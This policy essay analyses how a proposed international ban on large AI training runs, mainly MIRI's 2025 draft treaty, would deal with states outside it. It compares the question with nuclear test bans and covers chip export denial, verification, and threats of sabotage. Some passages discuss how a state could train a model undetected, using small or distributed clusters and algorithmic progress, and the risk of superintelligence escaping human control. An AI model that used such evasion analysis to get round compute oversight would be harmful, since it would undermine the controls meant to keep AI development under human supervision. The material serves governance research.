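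In 2018 the Pentagon reserved the right to resume explosive testing if the safety or effectiveness of the arsenal required it. If a warhead developed a serious fault that simulations could not resolve, and the United States still did not test, its technical advantages could no longer explain its restraint. The main reasons would have to be the fear of rivals and the norm.

Government records could help show, without a new test, whether self-interest or the norm kept the major powers from testing. The most useful might be those of the American discussion of May 2020, when the statutory ban had been gone for twenty-two years and some officials saw a test as a way to put pressure on Russia and China. If the opponents of that test argued mainly that American warheads worked, or that China would learn more than the United States, self-interest explains the decision not to go ahead. If they argued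 that other governments would condemn the United States as they had condemned North Korea, the norm explains more of it.

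## How would proposed bans on AI training runs deal with states outside them?

No international agreement limits the size of AI training runs. The United States and China have begun talks on AI risks, but the talks cover accident warnings and safety tests, not limits on training. Detailed plans for a ban come from researchers, and the main one relies on denying AI chips to states that refuse to join.

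The two governments announced their talks in late September 2026. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In the official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), each side promised to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two governments also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

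President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). By 21 November, neither appeared to have announced a session of the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations currently allow (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

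### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

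Article IV forbids any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A developer planning a run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models, but may not use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train them further.

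Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin of safety, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because algorithmic progress makes each FLOP more productive. They count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would reach it in little more than a day.

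Article III gives the main powers to an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. They can add others, but every decision needs consensus. A Coalition Technical Body approves methods, tracks chips and proposes new limits day to day, and either Council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

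A limit on training runs alone would ban only an event, as the CTBT does. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict what states may own, because a state with enough chips could break the limit very quickly. Article V gives parties 120 days to move every large cluster of chips into declared facilities open to inspection. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Article VI puts chip factories under monitoring. Article VII provides for continuous checks on how the declared chips are used, with methods that could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and remote switches to disable the chips.

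### The 1974 precedent

As a precedent for the compute threshold, Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. They say the treaty at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads, and they expect a cap on computation to hinder the development of more capable AI. They also value numerical limits because these prevent disputes over vague wording.

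The treaty is a good precedent for setting a numerical limit, but it is no guide to dealing with states outside it. It bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, which were already testing, and contained no terms for anyone else. India tested its first device the same year, with a yield far below the cap. Scher and colleagues write that precedents show that a measure is feasible, but not that it will work.

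In a footnote, they credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons anyway. They think a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure, and compare the danger of a single outsider building it to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". This is why the draft has much tougher terms for non-parties than the CTBT, which has almost none.

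### What an outsider would lose

Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, or the means of making such chips. Under Article VI, parties can normally sell AI chips to one another, but sales of chips or chip-making machines to non-parties face a "presumption of denial". Article VIII forbids parties to share restricted AI research with anyone, whether by publishing, teaching, funding or joint work.

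Another clause of Article VI would affect much more of an outsider's economy. It forbids parties to sell non-AI chips to a non-party unless the Coalition Technical Body authorises and tracks the sale. The clause covers chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. It carries no presumption of denial, so ordinary trade could continue, but the coalition could use it to put strong pressure on almost any country.

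A country outside the ban could still rent AI chips in a member country's data centres, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could later withdraw this access too. A country that only wants to use AI would therefore lose fairly little by staying out at first, but one that wants to train large models independently would lose nearly everything it needs.

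Scher and colleagues present the right to own chips as the main incentive to join, and compare it to the NPT, which lets states without nuclear weapons run reactors if they accept inspection. They also suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure. But part of the incentive is the removal of a threat, because they describe the benefit as being able to make and possess chips "without a protective response from other states".

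The terms of joining might also seem too demanding. A new member would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve its larger training runs, and either country could refuse. The training limits would also bind the United States and China, which makes them fairer than the NPT in one respect. But developers in those two countries own most of the powerful models that could stay in use. A government that rejected the CTBT as unequal, as India did, could make a similar complaint here.

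Denying advanced chips to states outside the ban has a good chance of working because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and that two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. China is developing its own supply chain, but it would be inside the coalition. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty led by China. The suggested solution is for Taiwan to accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

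The United States already restricts chip exports to third countries. In November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in overseas data centres. Washington can impose such rules alone, but China called this one unacceptable and threatened countermeasures. A joint policy of denying chips to third countries would require the two governments to agree on export restrictions, which now divide them.

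Stopping new sales also leaves a country with the chips it already owns. Under the draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a thousand would take about twelve days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. Stopping sales would gradually weaken a country outside the ban, because AI chips usually last only a few years, but it would not prevent a training run in the first months.

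A presumption of denial also leaves room for exceptions, like the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group made for India. Exceptions would be harder to obtain here, because either the United States or China could veto one for a state friendly to the other.

### If an outsider trained anyway

Scher and colleagues propose that countries respond to an AI project in a state outside the ban with diplomacy first, then economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, countries could turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" it. Article XII covers these "Protective Actions", and Article XI sets up a process for settling disputes so that parties do not resort to them unnecessarily.

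The notes on the draft suggest that these means include disabling data centres. Chips would be gathered in a few places partly so that other states could disable them more easily, and this prospect should deter cheating. It should deter members more than outsiders, because outsiders have no duty to gather their chips or declare where they are.

Two other clauses would make it easier to act against an outsider. Article I requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by others to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. A party that shielded an outsider, as China and Russia have shielded North Korea from new sanctions since 2022, would risk breaking the agreement. Under Article II, parties must assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The clause makes no exception for non-parties, so an outsider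 could not avoid a response by saying it was only training a better medical model.

None of this would make it lawful to attack a state outside the ban. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that has not signed it, and the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The United States and China could ask the Council for a Chapter VII resolution, like the ones that bind North Korea. But Russia, France and Britain also hold vetoes, and any of them might want to protect its own AI industry or a friendly state's.

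### Sabotage and smaller coalitions

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a plan that needs no treaty. They expect that if a state sees a rival close to dominance through AI, it will sabotage the rival's project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run and eventually attack the data centres physically. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the fear of sabotage could restrain every major power.

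In this plan it doesn't matter whether a state has joined an agreement. A newcomer would face the same threat of sabotage as anyone else, and a weak one could do less to retaliate. But the threat depends on rivals discovering the project in time and agreeing on how much AI progress is too much. Without a published threshold, a newcomer could not be sure what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to track advanced chips closely and keep them from dangerous groups, so their position on chip supply is close to the MIRI draft's.

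Other plans depend on a small group of states getting or staying ahead. Scher and colleagues cite *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as an example of racing ahead while slowing opponents. Amodei wants democracies to secure a lead, limit their rivals' access to chips, and then offer the benefits of AI to countries that support them. This gives outsiders a reason to cooperate, but it does not limit the leaders' own training, so a newcomer would be asked to accept a disadvantage rather than a rule that also bound the leaders.

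A ban agreed only between the United States and China would be simpler to negotiate than a worldwide one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, they think the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. This is a rough guess based on a comparison of countries by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but it suggests that a two-country ban could buy some time. They also propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, where the present US–China dialogue would fit.

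### Secret breaches and open ones

Much of the recent technical work is instead about how parties to an agreement could catch each other cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features built into chips to protection for whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, examines several possible agreements and how states could tell whether others were keeping to them. Both reports concentrate on states that have accepted a rule and largely leave aside how to make a state obey one.

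This focus on verification makes sense, because the United States and China would not accept a ban if each expected the other to cheat. But India, Pakistan and North Korea had never joined the CTBT, and they tested openly. With better verification, other countries would have learned more about the bombs but gained no new way to stop them. A state that openly trained a large model outside an agreement would pose the same problem. It would not be subject to inspections, and it might publish the model.

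Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations "do not prevent overt violations". For those, they write, the coalition would have to rely on export controls and enforcement. Some verification work would still help against states outside the agreement. For example, a register of every new chip would show how many had gone missing and perhaps where they had gone, but other governments would still have to decide how to respond.

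### The likely newcomers

American and Chinese developers train the strongest models. The estimates in the table come from the data behind *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch calls the figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

| Model | Developer's country | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of the draft's ceiling |
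| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (2025) | United States | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 500 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | United States | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 66 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | United States | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 21 |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | China | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | China | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | China | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 |

If the United States and China agreed first, the most capable newcomers would probably be their partners. Companies in France, Canada, South Korea and Japan have trained large general-purpose models, and India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have invested in their own. At least one of these countries has already trained a model above the draft's ceiling. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and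 was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training it took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

The institute trained Falcon on American chips rented through Amazon's cloud service, so a coalition that included the United States could have refused to supply the computing power. Most of the other likely newcomers also depend on American chips, and several depend on American military protection. Russia and North Korea have more experience defying sanctions but much less access to chips. India may be the hardest case, since it has skilled engineers, a large economy and a history of rejecting agreements it considers unequal.

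A newcomer could start from an existing model, because developers have published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many strong models. Anyone can download these open-weight models and train them further. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap on its combined index of capabilities was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of the lag was three months.

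The true gap may be larger. In October 2026 open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's four-month figure, the gap would be nearly eight months. The analysis also cautions that some private testers may have run Chinese models through outside companies whose poor service could have exaggerated the difference.

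These figures measure the gap between open and closed models, and most of the leading open models are Chinese. They show roughly how far behind the frontier a newcomer such as France or India could start if the United States and China stopped training now, not whether it could train a comparable model itself within eight months. After that, the newcomer would have to make its own progress, because American and Chinese developers would no longer be releasing stronger models for it to copy.

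A state outside the ban might need much less computation than the leading developers did. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150, with about one-eleventh of the estimated training computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is uncertain, but the difference is large enough to suggest that followers can use far less. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can recall model weights that developers have already released. Their limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training is meant to stop people from improving those models much, but a state outside the ban would not have accepted that limit, and on the draft's assumptions a thousand H100s could reach it in little more than a day.

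## Would a newcomer's AI training run do as little damage to a ban as a newcomer's nuclear test?

A newcomer's training run would probably do more damage to a ban than a newcomer's nuclear test. The Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests left the lead of the five established nuclear powers intact, and none of the five tested in response. A newcomer that defied a cap on training would end up with a usable AI model, could overtake the states that obeyed the cap, and might escape notice while doing it. An AI ban would be easier to enforce in one respect, because a few suppliers control the chips that a large training run needs, while India, Pakistan and North Korea could each make their own bomb material.

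### What the event leaves behind

A nuclear test destroys the device and produces measurements that help engineers trust or correct its design, but the state still has to build the weapons and the means to deliver them. North Korea first tested in 2006, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency did not credit it with warheads small enough for an intercontinental missile until 2017.

A training run leaves behind a usable model. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training, because they spread the model over many chips and save it at intervals. A state could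 therefore delete a model and still be unable to prove to anyone else that it had done so, a problem Barnett calls unsolved.

A ban on an event, such as a nuclear test, is forgiving because a state is back in compliance as soon as it stops testing. A state that broke a cap on AI training once and never again would also formally be back in compliance, but it would still have the model and could run it, copy it or publish it.

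India kept its bombs and the data from its tests, and other governments came to accept that. A model trained in violation of a cap need not be worse if it resembles the models that others may lawfully use. One copy runs on a few chips, but running enough copies to change an economy or an army takes a great many. The comparison fails for a model that can do AI research. Barnett points out that such a model could rapidly improve AI methods just by running, so its owner could keep advancing without another forbidden training run.

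### Overtaking the states that obey

The halt to testing preserved the five's lead in test data, so waiting has cost them very little.

A cap on training keeps the leaders from improving on the models they have already built, while a state that ignores the cap can keep improving. Suppose that the leaders stop at GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and that a newcomer can manage only a run the size of Falcon 180B's, about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the leaders' run is 17 times as large. If the newcomer starts with the methods behind GPT-5, and algorithmic progress then cuts the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, it can match GPT-5 with the same chips after about two years and seven months. If the computation falls to a sixth each year, it needs about nineteen months. After that the newcomer is ahead, and the leaders cannot respond by training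 a better model without breaking the cap themselves.

This simple calculation doesn't account for the newcomer's progress slowing once it catches up, as it should when there are no stronger models left to learn from. Until then, it can learn from them by, for example, training on their output. The speed at which followers have caught up in the past is therefore a poor guide to how quickly one would pull ahead.

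The leaders would also have the advantage of keeping their chips. If each chip ran at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 100,000 of them could repeat GPT-5's training in under three weeks. Scher and colleagues discuss keeping the chips as a weakness of their draft agreement, because a country that decided to break it might be able to do so quickly. They think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments scrapped the chips and the factories. Their draft keeps the chips as a compromise between safety and what governments would accept. A large stock of chips in American and Chinese data centres would at least let the leaders catch up with a newcomer that had passed them.

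But they could only use that advantage by ending the ban. The United States can use its test records without breaking its moratorium, but chips barred from training large models give no lead in models until someone trains one on them. A newcomer's run would thus give the leaders a reason to resume training, whereas India's tests gave the five no such reason to resume testing. Scher and colleagues foresee a similar problem with secret projects, writing that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that such a project succeeds against the risk of "nullifying the agreement" and building superintelligence themselves.

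Barnett is more hopeful, because he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the ban on others. Whether he is right depends on why they accepted it. If they believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, they would have reason to stop a newcomer that overtook them, but not to race it. If they see the ban mainly as a truce between rivals, the truce would lose its purpose once a newcomer pulled ahead. Baker and colleagues describe this second attitude when they warn that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage. A real agreement would probably rest on both motives, and governments could disagree about which mattered more just when they had to decide how to respond.

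### Does a newcomer far behind matter?

The United States and China might not need to respond to a newcomer that starts far behind. Its first model at the draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be weaker than many that already exist. Both countries would be as safe as before, much as India's 1998 nuclear tests did not change the balance between Washington and Moscow.

This is a good argument about the first breach, but it gets weaker with each year that the leaders stand still, as the calculation above suggests. It also depends on outsiders being able to tell how far behind the newcomer is, which they could estimate roughly from its chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines the results of 38 benchmarks into a single score of general ability, which rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of training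 computation. The score is a weaker guide to particular abilities, such as whether a model could help to design a weapon or automate research. Barnett also thinks governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

Even a harmless training run could damage a ban politically. Trent Lott cited India's and Pakistan's 1998 tests when he argued against the CTBT in the Senate, although the tests hardly affected American security. Opponents of an AI ban would have the same argument, and more money to promote it if, as Barnett expects, AI companies lobby against restraint.

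A coalition could therefore tolerate a run that produced a model well short of the best permitted ones, though not indefinitely, and only if the coalition said so and kept measuring the gap.

### Could outsiders see the run?

A state needs a fairly large explosion to confirm that most advanced weapons work, and the International Monitoring System would usually detect it. A training run causes no tremor and releases no radioactive gas, so outsiders have to look for the chips, and there may be quite few of them.

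A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 290 chips 100 days. This assumes that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Each chip then completes about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, and the run takes about 29,000 chip-days. (The MIRI draft assumes faster arithmetic, with which about 116 chips would be enough.) Scher and colleagues were unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 1,000 chips, so a run at the ceiling might already go unseen.

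Algorithmic progress makes the search harder. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years a state could train an equally capable model with about 32 chips running for 100 days. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the state would need about 8 chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory instead of hoping to find secret data centres. One reason is distributed training, which could let a state split a large run across networked sites that each looked too small to matter. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem. They designed their methods to oversee the use of thousands of chips for several months, a much larger operation than the run in the example.

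Detection mattered less in the nuclear cases than this might suggest, because the newcomers wanted the world to know they had the bomb, which deters only those who believe it exists. Some AI newcomers would be just as open, since a company that wants customers has to announce its model and a government may want the prestige. But a model can be used to write software, break into computer networks or help with research without outsiders knowing, and a state that wanted it for those uses would have good reason to keep its training run secret.

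Secrecy would also hurt the ban even if nobody was breaking it. Nearly every nuclear test is known, so each of the five can be fairly confident that the others are not setting off large explosions. Even so, the United States and Russia accuse each other of cheating or preparing to cheat. Governments that had to rely on chip records and informers to detect training runs would have many more grounds for suspicion.

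### How fast is algorithmic progress?

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how quickly the computation needed for a given performance falls, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. An older study of 231 language models, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a little under a threefold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

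Ho and colleagues relate a model's ability, C, to its training computation, F, by the equation C = k ln F + b. Here k measures how much ability increases with more computation, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because each generation used the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

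Ho and colleagues' range runs from one (no progress) to fifty. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold fall each year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the researchers do not know why the two differ. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their size, instead of the most capable models, they got a ninefold fall, with a range of three to forty.

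MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, it identifies the models that reached that score with less computation than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. The computation needed falls sixteenfold a year on the median line, and about sixtyfold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. The author expects a twentyfold fall, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and two hundred.

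These figures measure catching up, or how quickly others reproduce an ability that somebody has already reached, which is the right measure for a newcomer that starts behind. But the individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which weakens confidence in the figures. A critic who commented on the full version, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and that newer models make up for smaller training runs by computing for longer when they answer. The critic accepted that threefold was too low for catching up. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with a range of two to fifty.

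The table shows what some of these rates would mean after two years, for runs of 100 days on the chips in the example.

| Yearly fall in computation | Basis | Chips to match a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model | Chips to match GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Starting point | 290 | 19,000 |
| Threefold | Older estimate, to 2023 | 32 | 2,100 |
| Sixfold | Ho and colleagues | 8 | 530 |
| Sixteenfold | MIRI, median | 1 | 75 |
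| Sixtyfold | MIRI, weighted average | 1, for eight days | 5 |

The smallest chip counts are unrealistic, because that few chips would not have enough memory to train a large model. Barnett mentions limiting memory as one way to keep small clusters harmless. But even in the sixfold row, a cluster that intelligence agencies might miss could train a model as good as GPT-5.

### Would a ban slow it down?

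All these rates come from years when companies were training ever larger models, and a ban would change that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88 per cent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more in larger runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer's advantage over the older network grew from about sixfold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If much of the measured progress depends on increasing computation, it should slow when computation stops growing.

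The evidence for this comes from small experiments, of at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, whose results the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI also observes that models have become more capable in the last year although training runs haven't grown much, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

A ban could slow improvements in data as well. Developers often train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training computation. If nobody builds stronger models, newcomers will eventually have no better ones to distil.

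Limits on computation would not stop researchers from finding new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimated how much computation each had taken to develop. About half could have been developed under a cap set at either the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100 chips. He counted only published experiments, so the real totals were higher, though researchers with fewer chips would also have used them more carefully. The computation required has been growing by about two and a half times a year, and he expects tight caps to have more effect by 2028.

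This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Its rules would bind the countries that join. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but some of them could move to a country outside the ban. If AI systems took over much of the research, rules for human researchers would matter much less.

Progress under a ban would probably be slower than the catch-up figures suggest. The draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Under the example's assumptions, if progress continues at sixfold a year, such a cluster could train a model as capable as today's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model in 100 days after about nineteen months. If a ban cut the rate to twofold a year, reaching that point would take a little over four years. The coalition would have more time to lower the limit, but would still need to do so.

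### How many runs does a newcomer need?

India, Pakistan and North Korea could each stop after a few tests because a deterrent only has to be good enough.

There is no obvious point at which a state has done enough AI training. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, every tenfold increase in computation adds about 0.39 to a model's score, whatever the starting point. The scores of leading models have been rising by 0.55 a year. A state that wants the best model therefore always has a reason for another run.

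If a newcomer's methods and the length of its runs stayed the same, each step would also take ten times as many chips as the one before. A newcomer that began with 290 chips would need 2,900 for the next step and 29,000 for the one after. As it used more chips, it would become easier to find and to cut off from suppliers. Repeated breaches would also give the coalition time to agree on a response, as the Security Council eventually did with North Korea.

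Some newcomers might want only one run. A government that wanted a model in its own languages, under its own control, could train one, then declare a moratorium on further runs and keep to it for years. Companies replace their models quickly today because rivals keep releasing better ones. If most states obeyed a ban, a model would stay useful for longer, and its owner would have less reason to train another.

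### What suppliers can withhold

By 1998 India and Pakistan had the material and knowledge to test, so other states could only punish them by withholding something else, such as loans or aid. Suspending a World Bank loan to India did not make it harder for India to test again. A coalition enforcing a ban on AI training could withhold the chips needed for training. That would hurt the companies that sell them, as the 1998 sanctions hurt American exporters, but it would also make the next breach harder.

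This is the strongest reason to think an AI ban could survive a newcomer. Barnett believes outside pressure could manage a few states that refused to comply, and that governments can track new chips from the factory much more easily than they can find chips already sold.

Suppliers, however, have the most influence before a state has the chips, and much less once it has trained a model that runs on a few of them. Barnett warns that governments which expect a ban may stockpile chips before it begins. Krepon saw a similar effect in 1998, when the prospect of a permanent end to testing gave India a reason to test sooner. Denying chips also does little to stop a state from improving its methods. Barnett's earlier study concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the experiments.

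### Penalties that come back

Under a 1999 American law, India and Pakistan lose their relief from sanctions if they test again. An AI coalition could restore a violator's access to chips on similar terms, cutting it off again after another forbidden run. The violator would then have something to lose, as India has had since 2008.

The clause would need two changes to work for AI. First, states would have to accept inspections as a condition of receiving chips, because only inspectors could establish that a state had trained a forbidden model, whereas seismic stations can usually detect a nuclear test. Second, the coalition should rent out computing power instead of selling chips. A state that had bought 10,000 chips during its reprieve would still own them when the penalty returned, but a supplier can cut off a rented data centre the same day. Barnett also recommends giving small buyers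 remote access instead of selling them chips, because this keeps the chips in a few places where governments can track them.

Someone also has to decide when the penalty ends. In 1998 Congress began to ease the sanctions within nine weeks. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto each, which either could use to protect an ally. A rule that cut off access automatically and required both countries to agree before restoring it would prevent that, but it would also let either country keep the other's allies cut off indefinitely.

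### Letting a violator back in

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption for India is the nearest precedent for readmission, because India gained access to nuclear trade without giving up its weapons. A deal with a state that had broken an AI ban would likewise have to let it keep its model, since nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. In return for chips, the state could declare those it already had, move its large clusters into monitored sites, promise not to publish the model's weights and let inspectors check how it used the model. Barnett regards such monitoring as the minimum once a dangerous model exists, but doubts that it would be enough, because copies might have been moved elsewhere before it began.

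A violator that cannot regain its standing has little reason to stop, which was a weakness of the original Glenn Amendment. Excluding a violator also leaves its chips untracked. Barnett thinks that enough untracked hardware in states outside an agreement could make tracking unworkable for everyone, so each state that returns makes the rest of the system more reliable.

The danger is that other countries would copy the violator by training a model first and joining the ban once it was finished. The nuclear record is only slightly reassuring, because although no new state has tested since the suppliers exempted India, very few could have. Several countries outside the United States and China could train a large model, and a training run takes months, whereas a bomb programme takes many years.

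A coalition could reduce the temptation by making readmission slow and difficult. India waited ten years for its exemption. Even a five-year wait would hurt an AI developer badly, because its chips would wear out in the meantime. The coalition could also limit readmitted states to renting computing power for some years before letting them own chips again, while states that had never broken the rule could own chips throughout.

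How much a violation tempts other states would depend on how strong the resulting model is. If it is no stronger than the models already in lawful use, the violator has gained little over its neighbours, and the coalition should probably readmit the violator. If the model is stronger, terms like India's would let the violator keep an advantage that every compliant state had given up, and the American and Chinese governments would struggle to explain to their own developers why they should keep waiting. A coalition could publish this threshold in advance, so that a newcomer knew how strong a model it could train and still be readmitted, though some states would then train right up to the limit.
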